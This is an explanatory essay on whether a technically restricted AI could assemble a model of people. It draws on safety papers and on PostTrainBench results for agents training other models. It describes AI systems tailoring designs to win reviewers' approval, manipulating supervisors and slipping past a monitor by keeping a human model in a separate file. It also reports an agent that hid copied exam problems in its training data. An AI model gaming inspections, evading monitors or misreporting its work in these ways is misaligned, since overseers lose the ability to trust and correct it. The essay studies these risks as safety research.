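# Could an AI system restricted to technical work build the model of people it lacks?

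## What is a technically restricted AI system, and what does it lack?

A technically restricted AI system is one that its developers train on, or confine to, science, mathematics, engineering or code, while withholding knowledge of people. Such a system might design an enzyme or check a proof, but it would have little basis for predicting how a committee will vote. By contrast, today's leading AI systems are language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing and pick up a good deal about human beliefs, wishes and habits. Some AI safety researchers have suggested restricting very capable systems to technical work, arguing that a system that cannot predict people will find it harder to deceive or out-plan them.

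The restricted system lacks a human model, meaning any component that predicts what people will believe, choose, approve or do. To plan around people, a system must also be able to use those predictions when it chooses its actions. The human model and this ability together make up the strategic component. Developers can leave this component out, but it is less clear whether it stays out if the system can run its own programs, because a program can build or fetch things that the system never learned.

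### Why withhold knowledge of people?

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) make the case with an example in *Thoughts on Human Models*. Engineers have built a very capable AI system and want it to design the mass transit network of a new city. They are not certain that the system is safe, so they run it in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits which files, networks, machines and people the system can reach. They give it data from an invented city, then from some stranger ones. The designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and figures. The engineers must then decide whether to build the network.

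Engineers can only judge a transit design by how it looks to them. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether a good-looking design is actually good depends heavily on whether the AI system that produced it has a model of humans. A system that understands transit but not people will mostly produce good-looking designs by producing good ones. A system with an accurate model of human approval can also tailor its designs to what the engineers will approve.

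Let *p* be the share of candidate designs that are good, and *f* the share of bad designs that pass inspection. If every good design passes, the chance that a passing design is good is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Suppose half the candidates are good. If one in ten bad designs passes, a passing design is good about 91 per cent of the time. If nine in ten pass because the system has become skilled at pleasing inspectors, the figure drops to about 53 per cent, and the engineers learn almost nothing from the inspection. The numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect is the one Kumar and Garrabrant describe. They compare it to an exam, where a high score shows knowledge if the student studied the material but mainly shows a talent for passing if the student studied past papers.

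Leaving out the human model does not make the inspection fully independent. Engineers who reject a flawed design will adjust the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours versions whose flaws they fail to notice. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this but expect this effect to be weaker, because it acts only between versions and not within the system's search for a design.

Their other main reason concerns manipulation. If a bug left the system pursuing something its builders never intended, it might break into secured computers, hide its activity or win over its supervisors. A good psychological model would help with all of this by letting the system predict what mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook. In their words, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", so a fairly small error could turn one into the other.

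They do not present the case as decisive. A transit network is for people, and it is hard even to say what a good one would be without some description of what people want. They conclude that developers should model people very well or not at all, and should decide which early on.

### How developers build a model, and what they put around it

Developers make a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, they train it to predict text, which produces a base model that can continue a passage but has not yet learned to follow instructions. Everything after that is post-training, which includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples to change what the model does) and reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that score well, such as code that passes its tests, to shape later outputs). Rathi and Radford (2026) say in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*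 that pretraining supplies the abilities and post-training only draws them out in a usable form, and that removing an ability from a base model is extremely hard. This is why attempts to withhold knowledge usually start with the pretraining data.

*Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for programmers that shows the stages of training in a finished product. The software company JetBrains released the base model and two post-trained versions, one that answers directly and one that writes out its reasoning first. Mellum 2 is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and run or change them. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), so very capable models are available for download.

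A model by itself only turns an input into an output. A scaffold is ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory, a loop to work in or access to other models. An agent is a model that works in such a loop, choosing an action, carrying it out with a tool, reading the result and choosing the next action.

### Three designs

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a design called STEM AI, in which developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to check that the model is not reasoning about anything beyond these subjects. This check is included because a sufficiently able model might infer things that none of its training problems mention. Hubinger also calls the permitted subject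 matter a sandbox, meaning a limit on topics rather than on access to files or networks.

Hubinger argues that a STEM AI could bring enormous economic benefits without any knowledge of people, through work on protein folding or nanotechnology. But it could not help align later AI systems with human wishes, because its safety depends on never considering that subject. It might therefore speed up dangerous technology without advancing safety research. Hubinger also thinks that, with enough training, the best STEM AIs would probably still acquire goals that set them against humans. The hope is that lacking a model of people makes this easier to prevent.

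Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, uses "genie" for an AI system that carries out limited tasks for its user. Its entry *Behaviorist genie* describes a behaviourist genie, which may not model minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. Crude predictions of people could be acceptable, but a rich psychological portrait would not be. The entry sketches two ways to build such a system. Developers could give it an internal mechanism that detects when a problem is becoming one about minds and sends it to the approved models. Or they could use algorithms they fully understand, prevent the system from improving itself, and design its full set of abilities to exclude modelling people.

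The detector would have to catch every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model things that humans partly influence, such as prices, traffic and most of the contents of a computer. Human monitors could approve each new subject instead, but they would not keep up with a system that opened a new one every second. A commenter on the page argues that few developers would accept such a loss of usefulness, and that a method of control that fails as soon as the system thinks about people probably has some deeper fault that will cause trouble anyway. The second objection is strong against anyone who relies on the restriction alone, but weaker against Kumar and Garrabrant, who want a margin of safety in case the main method contains an undiscovered bug.

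STEM AI and the behaviourist genie are proposals. Several kinds of models with narrow or filtered training data exist, but they fall short of the idea in different ways.

Most current code models are specialised but not restricted to technical data. Kojic and colleagues report that about 70 per cent of the data in Mellum 2's first training phase was web text and general knowledge. The share fell in later phases but was still roughly 56 per cent across all 10.65 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). SantaCoder, an older model, comes closer to being restricted. According to *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), SantaCoder's training data was mostly source files in three programming languages, with ordinary language only in the comments, documentation strings and names. For *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), researchers went further and trained small models, each on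 a single kind of code, after stripping the comments from the Python files. Names and quoted strings still made up 23 per cent of the characters.

Small traces like this may teach a model something. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, was trained on English documents with only occasional scraps of French, yet showed some basic French when prompted. Kumar and Garrabrant note that puzzles carry some information about the people who designed them. A program full of names for customers, complaints and passwords presumably carries more. The French example does not show how much psychology a model could learn from such scraps.

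A science model can be trained on data that contains nothing about people. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences alone, leaving out viral proteins. Predictions about viral proteins got worse, more so in the larger models, while predictions about other proteins hardly changed. Two existing biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, also had viral material removed before training. A model trained only on protein sequences has no knowledge of people, but it cannot write software either, so it is a poor stand-in for the system Hubinger had in mind.

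The models most similar to a technically restricted system are language models trained on data with one subject removed. Rathi and Radford removed medical text one word fragment at a time and tried to leave biology intact. Their largest filtered model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text bearing on biological weapons from the data for models of 6.9 billion parameters and saw no loss of unrelated ability. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers filtered out a non-technical subject, discussion of AI systems, which their blocklist found in 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data.

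None of these projects withheld knowledge of people, and there is reason to think that would be harder. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts, which come from a small subset of documents, but works poorly on broad tendencies such as toxicity. Knowledge of people seems to include both. Social psychology findings appear in identifiable texts, but evidence that people get impatient, save face or trust a confident tone is spread across nearly everything people write.

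### What a system has learned and what it can reach

Filtering limits what a system has learned, while a sandbox limits what it can reach. O'Brien and colleagues separated these effects in an experiment. They prepared 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested their models with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models lacked the knowledge when they had to rely on memory, but they did well when given the passage, much as the unfiltered models did. A search tool would have the same effect. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive knowledge out of its model and supply it from a database to trusted users only.

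The experiment shows that a system can do a task without having the required knowledge in its memory, if a passage supplies it. But predicting a person is harder than answering a question from a passage, so the experiment does not show that a system ignorant of people could build a working model of them by reading a psychology textbook.

The gap becomes more important with execution access, which is permission to run code on a computer. A system that only writes text can describe a program, but a person must decide to run it. With execution access, the system can run the program itself, and the program may contain knowledge of people that the system lacks. The program could search files, call another model or train a new one on behavioural data, meaning records of what people chose, said or did in known circumstances. The original system's parameters would not change, and the knowledge of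 people would be in a separate file. Self-assembly here means that a restricted system puts together, from parts within its reach, a larger system that has the withheld ability. Hubinger and Arbital both warned in passing of something like it.

The system could also change the restricted model itself, if it had access to its own parameters and suitable data. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance on viral proteins by fine-tuning on the sequences they had removed, for about 80 dollars even with the largest model. Filtered language models are harder to restore. Those of O'Brien and colleagues resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the withheld kind of text, though Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing that safeguard would still cost less than 100 dollars for someone who already had the data.

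### Three grades of human model

"Knowledge of people" can be divided into three grades of ability. They differ greatly in difficulty, and a system might acquire one without the others.

The lowest is choice prediction, which means forecasting what people will pick, answer or approve in a defined task. Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a human model is of this kind, a program that predicts whether people will say yes or no to a described outcome. Even this is enough to spoil the transit inspection, because a system could test thousands of designs against the program and keep the one most likely to pass.

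The middle grade is persuasion, changing a particular person's mind in conversation. The evidence is mixed on whether this requires choice prediction and something more. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), persuaders tried to steer a target towards one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts and withholding others. The target was at first a simple program that responded only to relevant information. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, succeeded 65 per cent of the time when the researchers told it what the target knew and valued, but only 6 per cent of the time, no better than chance, when it had to find out by asking. Human persuaders succeeded 22 per cent of the time when told and 29 per cent when they had to ask. So o3 could use a description of a mind far better than it could obtain one. The researchers then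 replaced the program with people playing assigned roles. In the games where persuaders had to find things out, o3 won 51 per cent and human persuaders won 34 per cent. The samples were small, with 43 games for o3 and 44 for the humans, but o3 had found some way to persuade that did not depend on working out what its target wanted.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of experiments, which compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters. The AI systems shifted opinions on policy by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, and wrote 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54. When the researchers held an AI system to human length and speed, it no longer outperformed debaters who had since been coached. This suggests that the AI systems' advantage may have come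 from writing more, and faster, which weakens the claim that manipulation needs a psychological model. A technically restricted system with a large stock of facts and arguments might persuade its supervisors on a technical matter by overwhelming them with detail. But every system in these studies had learned from human writing, and the one held to human length and speed still argued as well as the coached debaters. These results don't show how much of that skill a system would have without human writing.

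The highest grade is strategic foresight, the ability to anticipate how people and institutions will react to a long plan as it unfolds. Out-planning people depends on this more than on the other two grades. A plan may run for months, each reaction changes the situation for the next, and institutions do not behave like large individuals. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) notes, for example, that simulating a group of foreign-policy advisers means specifying whose views the leader hears and who makes the final decision.

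There is little evidence at this grade. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) found that leading language models in simulated nuclear crises predicted their opponents' actions and reasoned about their opponents' reasoning without being told to. It suggests that these abilities probably came from training on human discourse, which a technically restricted system would not have had. Success in a simulated crisis also does not establish that a model can predict what real governments will do. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a similar study of a dispute over Greenland, covers only early escalation and short-term cooperation, and it has no matched group of human players to compare with the models.

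## Why might a system without knowledge of people end up building it?

According to Arbital, developers who built a behaviourist genie entirely from algorithms they understood would still have to stop it from "spilling over and creating other human models somewhere else". The entry briefly suggests treating this as part of a wider effort to prevent the genie from modifying itself or creating subagents, which are other AI systems that work on its behalf.

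Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* draws an analogy with people, who cannot rewire their brains to do arithmetic better and so made calculators. An AI system that could not change its own algorithms might likewise build an outside tool for a kind of thinking it lacked. Operators would have to supervise it constantly to notice, and they could still miss some cases. A commenter on the entry sees no meaningful difference between an AI system that modifies itself and one that designs other AI systems. The difference does look small if the system can run code, because a rule that protects its own parameters would not stop it from training a second model.

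Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the general problem. Suppose a system ranks some action as the best available, and its developers penalise what they think is every version of it. The system may then choose the most similar action that escapes the penalty. If the developers penalise modelling the reviewers, for example, the system might instead fit a curve to the column of acceptance decisions.

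### Shah's argument and Garrabrant's reply

Bensinger's *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (2021) records a February 2021 conversation between Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Shah mostly accepted that a STEM system somewhat more capable than people would be safe. Safety researchers worry about a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to act against its operators. To succeed, the system would have to predict its operators, which a STEM system could not do.

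Shah was more worried about systems far beyond human ability. A system with goals may seek more resources, which gives it a reason to learn about the outside world, including the people in it. It could "just start learning about humans, do it very quickly" and then act against its operators. At that level of ability, Shah preferred a system whose reasoning people had overseen throughout training. Such a system would learn about people from the oversight, but its developers could at least hope they had given it the right aims.

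Garrabrant replied, "I definitely don't want us to do this forever." He thought people would use the technical system temporarily, to develop technology such as brain scanning and vastly larger computers, and then use that technology to run something safer that did contain human values. He agreed that this postpones the problem, and Shah did not mind the delay. Shah said that both of them thought the approach was unlikely to work. Garrabrant argued that it was worth studying because he was not satisfied with any of the other plans either.

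Garrabrant's reply holds if a system becomes useful enough for the job before it becomes able to learn about people quickly. Neither Garrabrant nor Shah claimed to know how capable a system must be to reach either point. Being able to run code probably lowers the ability needed for the second, because the system then needs only enough skill to train or fetch a model that predicts people, whereas Shah imagined a system that figures people out on its own.

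By 2021 Garrabrant had a new main reason for avoiding human models, which he said was missing from *Thoughts on Human Models*. He guessed that with perhaps 20 years of hard work, researchers might learn to look inside a system and tell whether it is thinking about physics or about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether a system that models people does so to manipulate them or for a legitimate purpose. A ban on all thinking about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation alone.

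Even the broad ban would be hard to check. A comment on *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, a 2021 post by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, discusses one method. Developers train one network until a second network, the adversary, can't extract facts about people from the first network's internal states. But if the adversary already contains those facts, it can produce them without getting them from the first network, so its success wouldn't show that the first network contains them. If developers use a weak adversary without those facts, it may miss information that the first network holds in a disguised form.

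If the restricted system built its own model of people, Garrabrant's line between physics and people would be harder to use. If that model were stored in a separate file, the system's internal states might contain little beyond how to fit a predictor to a table. A monitor that searched those states for thoughts about people could find only ordinary engineering. Operators could still read the system's code and open its files, which is much easier than interpreting a network, but they would need to know which files to check.

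### Three occasions for building a human model

Shah's argument assumes the system has goals of its own. A restricted system could also build a model of people because a user asked for one, or because the model would help with an assigned task.

The most ordinary reason is that someone asks for something that requires a model of people. A transport engineer might ask for a program that forecasts how many commuters will change lines if fares rise. A system that is good at code could write and train the program without knowing why people dislike paying more. In Bensinger's transcript, Shah's view was that how much a system models humans depends mainly on the task people set, and less on the source of its training feedback. On that view, the restriction lasts only while the requests stay technical.

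Companies would have little commercial reason to keep AI systems restricted to technical work. A commenter on the transcript complained that Garrabrant and Shah had ignored money, since companies will use whatever gives the best results fastest and most cheaply. Shah accepted the point but offered no way around it, replying that he and Garrabrant both knew about these incentives and probably agreed on how strong they were. He guessed that Garrabrant would call them one more hard step, when every plan has some hard step.

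When a user requests a model of people, at least someone knows about it. The user can review the program, and the developer can set a policy of refusing such work. But if the finished program stays on a disk the system can read, the system can run it again later for a different job.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) restates an old argument about systems with their own goals. Even an innocuous goal can lead an agent to seek power and preserve itself, because both help with almost any goal. A system that aims only to discover better alloys will discover more of them if it keeps running and gets more computers. People control the power switch and the computers, so being able to predict people would help it do both. The paper also lists narrow knowledge among the ways to make an agent less dangerous, along with limits on its actions and on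 how far ahead it can plan. If the argument about seeking power is right, an agent with narrow knowledge has a lasting reason to broaden it.

One counterargument comes from Salib (2026), who argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI system able to improve itself should fear more capable systems, including those produced by its own self-improvement, for the same reasons people should. A restricted system that trained a new agent with a good understanding of people would face the same problem of control as its developers, and it might understand the agent's social abilities even less than they would.

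Salib's argument, even if it is correct, is a reason against building a capable agent, and a human model need not be an agent. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can model agents, including people, without being one. For example, a program that takes a proposal and returns the probability that a committee will approve it has no plans that could conflict with those of the system that built it. Salib's argument therefore doesn't apply to this kind of human model, which also takes fewer resources than an agent.

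### A materials designer and its reviewers

A system can also build a model of people while doing exactly the technical job it was given. In an invented example, a company uses a technically restricted system to design heat-resistant coatings for turbine blades. A panel of engineers accepts or rejects each design, and the system's score is the share they accept. The system can run code, and it has a log of 3,000 earlier designs with their test results and the panel's decisions.

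The system first tries to predict acceptance from the test results. This only partly works, because the panel has accepted some coatings and rejected others with almost identical measurements. The system then searches the log for anything else that separates the two groups, as it would if some coatings had cracked for no obvious reason. It finds that the panel more often accepts a coating whose composition resembles one it accepted before.

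Next the system fits a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Let *q* be a coating's test result on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *f* be 1 if the composition is familiar and 0 if not. Suppose the fitted sum is *z* = −2 + 3*q* + 2*f*. The predicted chance of acceptance is then 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). An excellent but unfamiliar coating, with *q* = 0.9 and *f* = 0, has *z* = 0.7 and a 67 per cent chance. A mediocre but familiar one, with *q* = 0.5 and *f* = 1, has *z* = 1.5 and an 82 per cent chance.

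The system tests the formula on several hundred decisions it left out of the fitting, and the predictions remain accurate. It then generates 100,000 candidate coatings and submits those with the highest predicted acceptance. Its score rises, but the coatings may be worse than before.

The fitted formula is a model of people because it predicts what they will approve. The system also uses these predictions to choose what to submit, so it has built a small strategic component. It needed no concept of a belief or a preference, and nothing in its code has to mention people. Developers could not easily forbid the method, because the system also uses it to predict which coatings will crack. A commenter on Arbital's entry about known algorithms imagined an agent that keeps replacing its features with ones that fit the data better, and was unsure whether to call this self-modification. The coating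 system does the same on a small scale when it adds familiarity to its list.

*Thoughts on Human Models* lists one difficulty of going without human models: modelling people may be the best way to perform well on some tasks. Christiano's *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* considers a system that learns to predict what a human would say because that is easier than learning to answer honestly. Christiano argues that hiding facts about people cannot fully prevent this, because training a system to answer people's questions already gives it enough information to infer how they see the world. Even if the coating company removed every psychology text from the training data, the system would still have the 3,000 human judgements the company supplied.

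The formula covers one panel and one kind of document. It could not predict how the engineers would respond to a request for more computing power, or to a lie. It is choice prediction, the lowest of the three grades of human model. It undermines the inspection of designs, which was Kumar and Garrabrant's first concern, but adds almost nothing to the system's ability to manipulate anyone.

The obvious remedy is to stop scoring the system on acceptance. *Thoughts on Human Models* calls for ways of turning useful tasks into well-specified ones that do not depend on people, and suggests that a purely algorithmic source could sometimes replace human feedback. The company could score each coating by how many hours it survives in a test furnace. Shah said in Bensinger's transcript that feedback on results can be fairly independent of people, while feedback on how a system reached its results gives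 it a good deal of information about them. He put the increase in that information for a physics system at ten times, a number he said he had made up. Many engineering tasks have no test like the furnace, though. People have to judge whether a design is easy to maintain or worth its price.

### Christiano's objection

In a comment attributed to him in an archived copy of Arbital, Christiano suspected a deeper fault in any method of control that fails once the system thinks about people. A commenter on the entry about known algorithms similarly argued that developers have already lost once an AI system is doing things they do not want, whether or not it goes on to design other systems.

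The objection is strong when a system has goals of its own. If it builds a model of its operators to outmanoeuvre them, its goals are the main problem, and its ignorance of people has only delayed the harm.

It works less well against the coating designer, which has no hidden goals and did what its score rewarded. Christiano could answer that the score is the deeper fault, which is partly true, since a system that keeps adjusting to the panel's decisions will drift towards whatever the panel likes even without the formula. But the formula makes the drift much faster. If the panel reviews 20 designs a week, the system can learn from only 20 decisions a week, but it can run 100,000 candidates through the formula in an afternoon. This fault in the score is also common, because any system that people grade by how its work looks to them has it to some degree. Developers could therefore have a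 system that is well controlled by most standards and still be worse off once it could predict them.

Christiano's objection in a later post, *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, applies much better here. He compares the approach to "security through obscurity", protection that fails as soon as someone discovers a secret. He distrusts any safety method that depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system. He also expects some information about people to leak in through the things they make, though he allows that moderate leakage might be harmless. For the coating designer, information leaks in through the grading process, and more leaks in with every decision the panel records.

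### What self-assembly would require

A reason to build a human model is only one of the things a restricted system would need. Self-assembly has six conditions:

1. There is an occasion, meaning a request, a task or a goal that makes a human model useful.
2. The system recognises the gap, or at least detects that something it cannot yet predict is holding it back.
3. It has the skill to write the scaffold and to train or adapt a model.
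4. It can reach the ingredients, which are computing power and either behavioural data or an existing model.
5. It has a way to test the result, such as past decisions that it kept out of the training.
6. It has a way to act on the output, so that the predictions change what it does.

The coating company met most of these conditions itself when it set up the review process. The score gave the system a reason to model the reviewers, the log provided the data to build and test that model, and submitting designs let the system act on it. The system only had to notice that test results did not explain every rejection and do some routine statistics. A system trying to anticipate a government's reactions over several months would find almost every condition harder to meet. Testing would be especially difficult because each trial would take months.

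An outcome that requires six conditions can still be likely if the conditions tend to hold together. As an illustration, if each has a 70 per cent chance and they are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12 per cent. If either all six hold or none do, the chance is 70 per cent, about six times as high.

The truth could easily lie in between, because some of the conditions share a cause. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the system is generally capable, in which case each condition has a 90 per cent chance of holding, and a 40 per cent chance that it is not, in which case each has a 40 per cent chance. Each condition still has a 70 per cent chance overall, but the chance of all six is now about 32 per cent. These figures are also invented, but they show why simply multiplying the probabilities of the steps in such an argument is a mistake.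 Splitting the same process into twelve steps at 70 per cent each could bring the product down to about 1 per cent with no new information about the system.

Skill, testing and recognising the gap probably do become more likely together as systems grow more capable. Access to ingredients and ways to act depend more on what developers permit. The chance of meeting all six conditions can't exceed the chance of meeting the least likely one, so if developers could hold the chance of access to the ingredients to 5 per cent, self-assembly would be at most 5 per cent likely however skilled the system became.

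## Can AI agents already train other models by themselves?

One condition for self-assembly is skill at writing scaffolds and at training or adapting models. Since early 2026, researchers have measured much of this skill by giving an AI agent a base model, a computer and a deadline, then scoring the model it produces. The best agents now do this well. Starting from a small Qwen base model, the strongest agent closes about five-sixths of the gap in score between that model and the finished version released by Alibaba, Qwen's developer.

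### The PostTrainBench test

In *PostTrainBench* (2026), Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues describe the usual test of an agent's ability to train other models. The agent gets a base model, an exam on which to raise that model's score, and ten hours on a single H100, a powerful Nvidia processor. It gets no starter code, training data or recommended settings. It can use the internet freely and run a script at any time to score its model on the exam.

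The four base models, which have 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, are two Qwen models, Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B and Google's Gemma-3-4B. The seven exams cover school mathematics, competition mathematics, graduate-level science, coding, function calling (turning a request into a precisely formatted command for another program), creative writing and health conversations. Each agent attempts all 28 pairings of model and exam.

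Agents may not train on the exam's questions, alter the scoring script or start from any model except the one provided. Another AI model checks the agent's code for violations, and a run that breaks the rules gets the untrained model's score.

PostTrainBench gives the agent a goal, a base model, computing power and a way to check its work, which is most of what self-assembly would otherwise require. The score therefore mainly reflects skill. All the agents tested also know a great deal about people, which a technically restricted system would not.

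### One run from start to finish

Rank and colleagues published a condensed log of a run in which Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, trained Gemma-3-4B for the coding exam. In the exam, Gemma has to write a short Python function from a description.

The agent wrote a seven-item to-do list, checked the clock and confirmed which processor it had. It then tested the untrained model on 20 problems, and the model solved none.

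Next the agent searched the web for a public collection of programming exercises and wrote a script for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on questions paired with good answers. To avoid training on the exam, the agent also wrote a filter that checked each exercise for more than 70 function names from the exam and discarded any exercise that contained one.

In its first attempt, the agent set the script to go through 203,178 examples twice. The job timed out after nearly 5 hours and 43 minutes, when it was 38 per cent complete and needed about nine more hours. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, went through them once in larger batches, and finished.

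Then the scoring script crashed because Gemma 3 can also handle images, and the trained copy lacked a settings file for them. The agent worked this out from the error message and downloaded the file from the original model's page. The trained model solved 28.7 per cent of 150 problems. With 48 minutes left, the agent trained again, making two passes over 30,000 examples, and the score rose to 37.3 per cent. The agent copied this version into the submission folder.

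The whole run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for the agent, plus at most about $30 for the processor. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a later paper that uses the same benchmark, reports that Google's finished version of Gemma scores 69.5 per cent on this exam, so the agent got a little over halfway to that score.

The agent's problems were a training job that was too large and a missing file. It dealt with them as a programmer would, without visibly using any knowledge of people. A restricted system that was good at code could plausibly have done the same, at least for a coding exam.

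### How far the scores have risen

PostTrainBench combines the seven exams into one score out of 100. The untrained models average 7.5, and the instruction-tuned versions released by their makers, Alibaba, Hugging Face and Google, average 51.1. In the March 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 23.2. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 17.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released only about six months before the paper, scored 9.9. The *PostTrainBench* abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, already gives 27.9 for the best agent.

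By November the best scores were much higher. *TrainExplorer* lists 36.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0 for the system it introduces, also called TrainExplorer. That system is a group of cooperating agents that all run on the open-weight model GLM-5.2.

A score of 39.0 against 51.1 is easier to interpret as a share of the gap between the untrained models and the makers' versions. On each exam, the share an agent closes is its models' average gain over the untrained models, divided by the average gain of the makers' versions. On school mathematics, for example, the untrained models average 20.4, the makers' versions 87.0 and TrainExplorer's models 78.5, so TrainExplorer closes 58.1 / 66.6, or 87 per cent, of the gap.

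Rank and colleagues weight each exam by 1 / (*m* − *b*), which gives more weight to exams where the makers' own training helped less. Multiplying an agent's gain on an exam, *s* − *b*, by that weight gives the share of the gap the agent closed, so the overall share is the plain average of the seven exam shares. TrainExplorer's overall share is (39.0 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5), or 72 per cent, and averaging its seven shares gives the same figure.

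*RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results, using a revised version of the benchmark that omits function calling and a single base model, Qwen3-4B. The untrained model scores 15.5 and Alibaba's version 61.2. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 53.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50.8. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier averages because Qwen3-4B is a favourable case. TrainExplorer scored 49.5 with it but only 33.1 with Gemma.

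The table gives the share of the gap each agent closed, in per cent, calculated from the published scores.

| Exam | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Claude Fable 5.1 (Qwen3-4B only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 89 | 111 | 108 | not included |
| School mathematics | 31 | 74 | 87 | 95 |
| Graduate science | 61 | 78 | 84 | 77 |
| Coding | 20 | 87 | 79 | 109 |
| Health conversations | 28 | 53 | 63 | 103 |
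| Creative writing | 9 | 36 | 49 | 108 |
| Competition mathematics | 12 | 21 | 35 | 44 |
| Overall | 36 | 66 | 72 | 83 |

Shares above 100 mean that the agent's models beat the makers' versions. This happened early with function calling. One agent in the March paper trained Gemma to score 89 per cent on that exam, while Google's own version scored 67. Google's engineers had far more computing power, but they were building a model for conversation, coding, many languages and much else, while the agent only had to prepare Gemma for one exam.

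Such a narrow model would make a poor general assistant. But choice prediction, the lowest grade of human model, is also narrow, and a review panel's past decisions provide a clear score to train against. The agents' strengths should therefore transfer best to this kind of human model. Nothing in PostTrainBench resembles strategic foresight, the highest grade.

### How much of the gain is new ability?

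Some of the early progress came only from fixing the format of answers. Base models can often answer a question correctly but fail to present the answer in the required form. The science exam is multiple choice, and random guessing would score 25 per cent, yet the untrained models average 8.5 per cent. An agent that only taught them to name an option every time would close 60 per cent of the gap. Claude Opus 4.6 closed 61 per cent, so its models were barely better than guessing. If the gap is measured from 25 per cent instead, Opus 4.6 closed about 4 per cent of it and TrainExplorer about 60 per cent.

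Rank and colleagues also tested the untrained models with a few worked examples in the prompt. This raised the average score from 7.5 to 18.1, higher than many of the agents in the March paper achieved. The researchers expected that agents could reach about 30 fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought getting close to 50 would probably take reinforcement learning, imitation of stronger models or new methods. The leading agents have since scored well above 30.

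Cheating makes some scores harder to interpret. The AI judge flagged Claude Opus 4.6 for using exam material in 12 of its 84 runs. In one case the agent copied exam problems into its training data and added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying less obvious. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can miss cheating or flag an agent wrongly. A system building a human model for its own use would have less reason to cheat this way, because a predictor that has memorised old decisions is little help in predicting new ones.

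Agents are also erratic. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, closed about half the gap on creative writing but only 10 per cent on function calling, where other agents do well. On three of the four base models, its function-calling score was exactly that of the untrained model. The benchmark assigns this score to disqualified runs, so the low average may be a poor measure of what Kimi K3 can do. Erratic results matter less if a system can try again. An agent that succeeds in half its attempts has about a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, if the attempts are independent.

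### Writing and health advice

Five of the exams have answers that a program can check. The other two require text addressed to a person, which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, grades. In the writing exam, it compares each answer with one from Alibaba's finished Qwen3-1.7B, so Qwen3-1.7B itself scores exactly 50. The health exam has 245 questions, each with a conversation of at least five turns, and GPT-5-mini marks the replies against a checklist that emphasises completeness.

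The writing and health exams come closest to testing skill with people. A story must appeal to a reader, and a reply about a worrying symptom should consider what the patient has said and might still need to know. In March 2026 agents were poor at training models for either exam. Claude Opus 4.6 closed 9 per cent of the gap on writing and 28 per cent on health, the same as the untrained models achieved with a few examples in the prompt. By November Kimi K3 had closed 51 per cent on writing, and Claude Fable 5.1 then beat Alibaba's version of Qwen3-4B on both exams.

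Writing a good story is a different ability from predicting what people will choose, believe or approve, and a system can have one without the other. The formula in the coating example predicts a panel's decisions but cannot write a sentence. Training a model to write good stories therefore doesn't show that an agent can build a model of people.

The grader, GPT-5-mini, is also an AI model, so a high score may not reflect what people prefer. The result does support the narrower conclusion that agents can train a model to score well with a judge they can consult as often as time allows. The coating designer did something close to this with its formula, and Kumar and Garrabrant worried about the same problem with inspections. A restricted system could not consult human reviewers that often, so it would need a stand-in like that formula.

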